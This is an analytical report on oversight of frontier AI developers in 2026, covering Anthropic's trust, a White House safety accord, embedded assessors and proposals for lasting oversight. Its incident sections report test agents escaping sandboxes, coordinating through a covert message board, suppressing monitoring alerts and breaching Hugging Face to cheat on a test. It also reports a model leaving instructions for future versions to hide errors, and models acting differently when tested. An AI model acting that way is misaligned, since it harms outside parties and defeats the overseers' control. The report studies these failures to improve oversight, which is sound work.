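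Altman and his staff had no formal power to overrule OpenAI's directors in 2023, so they relied on the threat to the company. A similar alliance at Anthropic would have a legal way to overrule the trust. Whether that makes the company less safe depends on which side is more likely to be wrong. Employees who have given away much of their stock may care about the mission more than the trustees do, and they know the models better. But they also work for the founders, so the trust has little protection when it needs to restrain the founders if they can overrule it with their staff's help.

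The trust's authority should eventually grow. The founders' special share expires once enough of them leave, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. This would be unusual, since oversight bodies are usually strongest just after their creation. But the founders started the company only in 2021 and all seven are still there, so the trust may not gain full control until long after the company has made its most dangerous decisions.

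Some legal duties will apply in the meantime. Anthropic, like OpenAI's commercial company, is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, and its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, compared this with Twitter, whose directors had to choose between resisting Elon Musk and selling to him at a high price. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they might have had to consider more than the price. The duty gives directors a good legal reason to accept a costly delay, but it doesn't specify how much cost they must accept.

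Delaware's oversight duty probably applies to AI safety at Anthropic as well. Anthropic's directors could hardly claim that AI's dangers are a side issue, because the company put responsible AI in its founding documents and warned investors about those dangers. As at BP, though, regular meetings and reports would probably satisfy the duty.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

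- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
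- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This arrangement is close to the three lines model, except that the auditor is outside the company. BP had most of these layers before the Texas City explosion. The main addition is the external auditor, whose value depends on its mandate.

The accord leaves most of that mandate open. As National Law Review notes, it sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and the companies need not publish the results. A company could choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, pay for the audit and keep the report private. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Business Standard adds that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly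 to develop standards.

The committee it describes is therefore much less defined than the bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic:

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | The accord's board committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Foundation directors, led by Kolter | Five trustees with no financial interest | "Independent" directors, with no stated test |
| Information | Supervises safety evaluations | Approved risk reports and reviewers' feedback | Reports from control teams and auditors |
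| Authority | Can halt a release | Elects directors; cannot stop a model itself | Ensures fixes, by unstated means |
| Who can weaken it | OpenAI, if the attorney general agrees to change the memorandum | Founders and employees acting together | The company, at any time |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency enforces it. Supporters can argue that flexible promises suit a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Short and Toffel's findings on air pollution support the case for promises made without threats, but not for doing without inspectors. The signatories' records are also a concern, because three of them had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during testing.

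Each company judges its own progress under the accord, as in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The accord could become more like the nuclear industry's inspections if the signatories shared their audit results with one another and had a regulator's backing. Its text acknowledges that the four steps might one day become law.

OpenAI already had a committee that could take on the fourth layer. Anthropic disclosed a board safety and risk committee, whose members include Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, in the prospectus it filed four weeks after the signing, according to KSL. The trust apparently put both directors on the board, so the committee is more independent of the founders than the nominating committee is. For the external layer, thezvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept embedded assessors (outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company)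 whatever its competitors do. Anthropic did not promise to slow down unilaterally.

The other signatories can satisfy the fourth layer without creating a new committee. Under the accord, a company need only "designate" an independent committee, and the 2003 listing rules already require listed companies such as Google's parent, Meta and Nvidia to have an audit committee of independent directors. A company could simply add AI safety to that committee's duties. The committee would then have to oversee model evaluations as well as the accounts, perhaps without any member who understands the evaluations. Even the separate risk committees that the law required at banks had no detectable effect, so an audit committee given an extra duty is unlikely to do better.

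Independence will be hardest to establish at xAI. SpaceX owns the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Musk, who runs SpaceX, signed the accord for xAI. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* that SpaceX's share sale concentrated power in his hands. Directors there might count as independent because they have no job at xAI and no contracts with it, yet still owe their seats to Musk, whose decisions they are supposed to check.

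Meta's record is another reason for outsiders to want audit results published. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders could see some of the harm themselves. Shareholders would find it much harder to press a board about an AI model's hidden weaknesses if only the company, its auditor and a few directors had read the audit report.

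## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about oversight

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI models broke into another company's computers. By then, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had held written authority to halt a release for about nine months. Unlike the reforms at BP and Boeing, the committee was not a response to an earlier disaster, so the breach tests whether oversight set up in advance works. Outsiders have since learned a good deal about what the models and staff did, but very little about the committee's actions.

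### The breach of Hugging Face

The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off safeguards that its commercial products use and relied on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to contain the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped, compromised some of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to cheat on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

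Staff had several chances to stop them. This timeline combines OpenAI's account with one by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that want OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company:

- Late May: an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- June 27: staff linked suspicious activity to the security test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
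- July 4: the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7.
- July 8: agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board.
- July 11 to 13: agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on July 16.
- July 20: OpenAI connected the attack to its own models, and it said so publicly the next day.

About eight weeks passed between the first warning and OpenAI's disclosure. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it, so the warning had stopped partway up the company, much as methane readings did at Pike River.

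OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

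Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain says those breaches happened because staff had accidentally left the models without a sandbox, and calls OpenAI's breach arguably the most serious. According to Reuters, AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

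### What OpenAI's committee is known to have done

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the attack, it promised a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and it repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later. The summary it published on August 26 covers the missed warnings and the new controls but does not mention the committee. Outsiders therefore know that the committee was supposed to oversee the review, but not what its members asked or read, or whether they changed anything.

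Even less is known about the weeks before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee needs different members or more courage if the directors knew and did nothing, and a better source of information if they were never told.

The evidence that the committee had used its powers earlier is better. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally requested a delay of models. He said its questions had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is more than anyone has shown for the committees at BP or Boeing. But OpenAI has not published when or why the committee asked for the delays, and because nobody resisted, the requests are weak evidence that the committee could use its authority if someone objected.

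The power to halt a release would not have prevented the breach, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's mandate also covers how OpenAI develops models, and the committee can require safeguards, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right to approve the company's actions. At BP and Boeing, too, the next accident came from a part of the business that the reforms had not properly reached.

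The committee may also lack the means to find things out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Paul Christiano, who joined in September, can judge technical answers, but he still relies on others to bring problems to him.

### Commitments weakened before the breach

Two sets of written commitments had weakened earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the change was meant to avoid slowing development, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

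The argument for this change is reasonable, because a pause by one company achieves little if less careful competitors overtake it. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and that is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Competition, a form of the pressure to save money and effort that Rasmussen described, explains the change better than forgetting a past disaster could, because no disaster had happened.

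OpenAI changed its rules less directly. In May it published the Frontier Governance Framework, a second set of safety rules to comply with Californian and European law. Its older Preparedness Framework stayed in effect. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document leaves out the older one's promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and applies largely to models that outsiders use. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new rules. The rules with the clearest legal force therefore applied least to internal testing, where the accident happened two months later.

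### Pauses and a shelved release

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

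Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, besides the pause, the company held back its largest planned training run and stopped many other projects until they met stricter security standards. Monitoring now adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. After a serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27, by contrast, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

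OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. It was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI was supposed to update the framework before any model reached a critical level, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company classified Astra as critical first. OpenAI had to work out Astra's safeguards as it went along.

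In September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions, Press Trust of India reported. Late that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. ITPro reported that the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks (linked from *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The shelved release is the best public evidence that safety concerns can override a commercial plan at OpenAI, though it is not known whether the committee had any part in the decision.

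The company has also promised more safety documentation. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those nuclear operators prepare, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the board committee "may" oversee these decisions. Read literally, that wording doesn't require any of them to reach the directors.

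### Changes among the safety staff

The people who apply these rules were changing too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the breach. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding it, but both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biology and cyberattacks. The company described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

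If OpenAI is right and the people who took over the work have the old team's powers, this is a case of absorption. OpenAI said that the leaders for each subject report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, but did not say whether those leaders can stop anything. Constantin also worried that no single team now sees the whole picture. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had announced his departure days before the attack, so the company made these changes while also replacing the person in charge of them.

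Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the breach, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reports both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

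Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three also say that current employees are now afraid to speak up. If so, that is a problem even if OpenAI had good grounds, because neither the committee nor outside assessors can do much about a danger that staff won't mention.

### The embedded assessors

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

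| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
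| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI argues that public reports by independent experts will show more clearly how it manages risks. Depending on the task, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, far more than outsiders normally see. Apollo's right to publish is also fairly strong. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. At BP, by contrast, the Baker panel left it to the directors to report the monitor's findings to the public.

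Restricted contact with staff is a more serious weakness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. PG&E's monitor, by contrast, could question workers in the field and arrive unannounced.

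thezvi makes a more basic objection, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is a monitor's main job. The four are closer to specialist inspectors, each looking at one part of the plant, and even good reports from all of them could miss a warning like the one that failed to reach the leaders handling the July outage. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence release decisions, which would come closer to monitoring.

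Outside investigators also have little time. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months is much better than six days, but PG&E's monitor needed more than one season to show that the company was clearing trees in the wrong places.

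OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Assessors work without the company's messaging system and need permission before talking to employees, and few employees face those restrictions.

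### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the day it announced the assessors. He alleges that the company broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance by misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

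OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta called the breach one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is different from 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations very differently. California also wants the company to give up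 any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to make its testing safe, which would matter most, as the court order did at PG&E.

The second named defendant is the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the safety committee. If the case goes far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, it could reveal what the directors knew before the attack, much as the official inquiry did at Pike River.

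### Near misses or a first disaster

The breach was a real accident for Hugging Face, which lost private code and credentials, but it was a near miss compared with Texas City or the 737 MAX crashes. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) calls it a foreseeable governance failure, because OpenAI chose the model, the test and which safeguards to omit. Both descriptions fit, since an accident that a company should have prevented can still be a useful warning.

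The limited damage is not reassuring, because the sandbox failed, the monitors were off, and the early warnings did not reach the right people. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, which suggests that their training helped a little, but hundreds of others joined in. The damage may have been limited mainly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. Agents with another aim might have done far more harm with the same access.

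The table applies the tests of activity and authority to what was public by late November 2026.

| Body or response | Activity | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board committee | Unknown since the breach, beyond a promise to oversee the review | Partly shown: two formal delays before the breach |
| Training pauses | Passed | Passed, though the committee's part is unknown |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Passed | Passed: OpenAI held back a planned release |
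| 30-minute rule for alerts | Unknown | Written down, with no published case of its use |
| Preparedness work | Continues, in disputed form | Unknown |
| Embedded assessors | Just beginning | None: they can only report |
| California's lawsuit | Just beginning | Depends on the court |

Oversight worked best when OpenAI itself decided to stop work. Those decisions show that the company can sacrifice a lot for safety a few weeks after an alarming event, which is also when drug companies and coal mines were most careful. But a company that chooses to pause can also choose to resume, so the decisions are weak evidence of what it will do once the alarm has faded.

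AI developers can judge a reform sooner than refineries can, because their incidents are more frequent. Refinery disasters are so rare that ten years without one is little evidence that a reform worked. Suppose that a developer loses control of agents 80 times in one year and 40 times in the next. If the underlying rate had not changed and the incidents were independent, the chance of a difference that large would be less than one in a thousand. Real incidents are not fully independent, because agents can share methods. The count would also fall if the company ran fewer tests or searched less carefully for incidents. But if someone outside the company checked the count and the number of tests, directors could learn within a year or two whether a reform was working.

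## How an AI developer could set up oversight that lasts

Directors can count incidents to judge whether a reform is working, but they first have to choose the reform. Most of the evidence they could use to choose one comes from refineries, mines, aircraft factories and nuclear plants. AI differs from those industries, so some of their lessons apply less strongly to it and others more strongly.

### How far the industrial lessons carry over

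AI models change much faster than refineries. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a monitor with a five-year term would see about 17 of them. They argue that tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Checks on logs, access controls and monitoring last longer, and checks on who may make which decisions last longest. If so, the industrial lessons about directors' powers should transfer better than those about inspection methods. But this ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement, and AI developers' governance has not been especially stable. For example, Anthropic's trust held a majority on the company's board for less than seven weeks.

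A model can also cause harm before anyone releases it, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports another example, OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A committee that reviews only releases would leave the same kind of gap as at BP and PG&E, where people died in a part of the business that the reforms had not properly reached.

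According to the same article, earlier research by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they detect a test. At Carnival, staff prepared the ships before inspectors arrived. An AI model might change its behavior for a test without any help from staff, so an AI developer has more reason than a shipping company to give weight to records of ordinary use over clean test results.

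Other differences make these lessons less applicable to AI developers. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers have little historical data and often have to rely on forecasts. Refiners know from past explosions which leaks and alarms to watch, but AI developers can only guess which of their many small incidents resemble the start of a catastrophe.

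AI regulators are also new. The nuclear industry's inspection body could turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant, but frontier AI has no regulator as well established. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026 showed that the US government can switch off a leading model overnight. But inspecting a company for years takes much more expertise.

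Finally, AI developers might not get a second chance after the worst kind of accident. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligent AI built without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Others consider such fears overblown. If Christiano is even partly right, developers can't count on becoming careful after a fatal accident, as coal mines did. That is a strong reason to set up oversight early. But unlike BP and Boeing, which designed their reforms for dangers they had already seen, AI developers would be preparing for one that hasn't happened yet, so nobody can be sure how much oversight is enough.

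### Power to stop work

At OpenAI, a release goes ahead unless the Safety and Security Committee objects. A developer could instead require its safety committee to approve the largest training runs, the first internal use of a new model and the model's release. The work would then wait if the committee did not meet or managers did not send it the evidence.

In the earlier example, OpenAI's committee had a 41 percent chance of stopping a dangerous release, because four steps all had to succeed. The new default could raise that chance to 64 percent (0.8²). A missing report or a postponed vote would no longer let the release go ahead, so only two steps would remain, understanding the danger and making the company obey. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that directors refuse to approve a model they know too little about. Managers could also send a report that looks complete but leaves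 out the danger.

The best industrial example is the ban on moving fuel at TEPCO's nuclear plant, which stayed in force until the company had improved its security. But a regulator imposed that ban, and the plant was already idle. None of the companies studied here had a board committee whose approval was needed for work to continue, so the evidence for this design is mostly indirect.

The obvious drawback is delay, which could let a less careful competitor get ahead. Stopping can also be dangerous, as PG&E's customers with medical needs found when the company cut their power. A developer should therefore let staff make urgent security fixes without waiting for a vote and have the committee review them afterwards.

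A more serious objection is that part-time directors with a long queue of decisions would approve everything. They probably would if every small update needed a vote, so the default should apply to only a few decisions a year. OpenAI already requires safety reviews before a model's internal use and before its release, so directors could vote at those points, when the company has to stop anyway.

### Expert directors with their own staff

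BP's directors had to rely on employees to tell them what the safety data left out. Directors who understand AI would be harder to mislead, particularly if their different technical backgrounds gave them different blind spots. But even an expert who meets managers a few times a month can miss a problem that nobody mentions. The committee should therefore have a few researchers and engineers whom only it can hire or dismiss.

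The evidence for this is weak. Diablo Canyon's safety committee has its own consultants, but it is hard to find anything the committee has clearly changed. Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2008 crisis, so expertise without a duty to put safety first could increase risk.

A small staff would cost a frontier developer very little. Finding suitable people would be harder, since many of those who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them and may own shares. The committee's staff could also turn into a second management team, which would blur who was responsible for a bad decision. To avoid this, the staff could have the right to examine anything and report on it, while managers remained responsible for fixing any problems the staff found.

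### Reports that bypass management

Schuett wants frontier developers to adopt internal audit, the third line of the three lines model. His earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), applied the whole model to AI. The auditors would report to the board, so part-time directors would no longer depend only on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. A chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would advise it on how far to trust that assessment.

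Schuett suggests several tasks for these auditors:

- Look for dangerous capabilities that the company does not test for.
- Challenge optimistic interpretations of test results by the people who built the model.
- Hire outsiders to attack the company's security and find its weaknesses.
- Attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company follows its own safety rules.
- Take reports from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

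None of OpenAI's embedded assessors checks whether the company keeps its promises, so the fourth task would fill that gap. The fifth task might have brought the message board warning of May 2026 to the directors' attention.

Schuett saw no public sign that frontier developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed board committees for safety. The White House accord adds an internal team that checks controls, but does not specify who can hire or dismiss the team's members.

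Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud. Those studies cover ordinary business risks, and the link may exist because well-run companies have better auditors. BP's internal auditors found serious problems, but managers chose the wrong ones to fix. Directors should therefore decide when a finding counts as closed.

Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors are good enough to recognise bad practice. To address the last two problems, Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company and specialists from outside. The insider can handle the most sensitive material, and the outsiders bring skill and some independence. They also recommend auditing different things at different intervals. About three major models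 could come out between annual audits, so a yearly review might be frequent enough for the committee's powers but not for the tests of a model's behaviour.

European rules may encourage developers to adopt this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body. It does not require internal auditors to do the checking.

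Schuett warns that too many uncoordinated reports can cause "assurance fatigue", in which a board loses track of what nobody has checked. OpenAI's directors may soon hear from safety staff and four embedded assessors. Someone has to compare their reports and identify what none of them covers, and the head of internal audit is the obvious choice.

### A mandate that covers training and internal use

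Most of the wildfire deaths during PG&E's probation came from fires that started before the court extended the monitor's mandate to wildfires. BP and OpenAI also had accidents in areas their reforms covered poorly. However, all three companies became famous for their accidents, so they may not be typical.

Anthropic has come closest to a broad mandate. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving METR staff "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are allowed to publish findings on risks, incidents and practices, but have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants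 six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

The main drawback is weaker security, because each additional person with access to a model is another way a thief might get it. Gomez and colleagues describe precautions such as secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different people.

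A small team with a broad mandate can also examine each area too lightly and miss something, as TEPCO's outside committee may have done with security. A sensible compromise is to give assessors the right to look anywhere and have them publish each year which areas they did and did not examine.

### Funding that the company cannot withdraw

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the work well, but it would risk losing more business over a harsh report than a firm with only the evaluation contract would.

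The developer could pay several years' oversight costs in advance into a fund that its managers do not control. Carnival had to pay for extra audits without choosing the court's monitor, which shows that a company can finance its own scrutiny. There is little direct evidence that such an arrangement makes assessors tougher. The Health and Safety Executive plausibly suspects that contractors tell managers what they want to hear, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

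Even with protected funding, assessors would still have reasons to please the developer. Access to unreleased models may be worth more to a research group than a fee, and a company can give more access to a friendly group. The contract should therefore fix the assessors' access for its whole length. Assessors may also hope for a job at the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols, which may help with this problem.

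### Publication

Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV. Anthropic later gave METR better terms, under which it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what the company removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

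Publishing such objections takes little effort and makes a cover-up harder. At PG&E, it also let readers compare the monitor's claims with those of the company and the judge. But PG&E is only one case, and the company still caused fires.

The usual objection to publishing findings is that they could help hackers or competitors. This justifies removing details, but rarely withholding the number of serious problems and how many remain open. A better objection is that employees may hide near misses if each one becomes a news story. Assessors should therefore leave out the names of staff who report problems, and the company should promise not to punish them. An Australian government review of an OpenAI incident has recommended exploring legal protections for such reports.

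### An end date tied to tests

Judge Alsup thought PG&E's probation had failed, but he had to let it expire. An AI developer could avoid this by agreeing that outside assessors will stay until the company passes a test. For example, the assessors could secretly plant examples of known bad behaviour in internal records and count how many the company's monitors catch. If they plant 60 and the monitors catch them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent, using 3/n as the approximate 95 percent upper confidence limit. To show that they miss less than about 1 percent, the monitors would have to catch 300 in a row.

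METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors once, according to thezvi, so such tests are practical. They show only whether monitors catch the kinds of behaviour that the assessors thought to plant. The company should therefore have to pass such a test again whenever it trains a substantially different kind of model.

The FAA used a test of this sort before it returned Boeing's full authority, though we don't yet know whether Boeing's standards will last. An open-ended arrangement could also cost more. Assessors who enjoy the work or the access might make the test too hard, so both sides should agree on the pass mark before the first test.

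### An outside body able to impose costs

A board can rewrite a committee's charter, dismiss its staff and let an assessor's contract lapse. Oversight is more likely to last if someone outside the company can impose serious consequences for such steps. This design choice has the best support of the eight, because sites that regulators watched closely were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and TEPCO could not load fuel until it had met its regulator's conditions.

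Anthropic compares METR's staff to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison makes METR's position look more secure than it is, because a bank can't remove its inspectors, while METR works at Anthropic because the company agreed to let it in.

An industry body might eventually supply some of the missing pressure. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one with a majority of independent experts on its board, funded by AI companies and backed by the US government. According to TechCentral, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

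In mid-September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with other leading companies (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

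The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA works under government oversight, which is probably the most important part of the arrangement, and the plan leaves it out. Stan adds that nobody has specified the authority's enforcement powers.

According to 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Accreditation would be useful because the White House accord sets no standard for who may audit a model. The founders have not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round, so the worry about less careful competitors would remain.

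Like the nuclear industry's inspection body, the planned body would have few members with similar technology, which would help. To work as well, it would also need teams that visit each company, chief executives who see one another's results, and a regulator to call when a member refuses to improve. Without these, it would look more like the chemical industry's programme before 2005, under which companies assessed themselves. One person who had worked with an earlier AI industry group told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation. Such an organisation could exist without changing how companies work, a danger that Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling describes.

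Independent experts are also scarce. The people under consideration as scientific advisers reportedly include Christiano and METR's head, Beth Barnes, though the founders had not approached everyone on the list. They are well qualified, but Christiano helps oversee OpenAI and Barnes runs an assessor that both companies use. If they also helped write the standards for assessors, few qualified people would be left to check their work.

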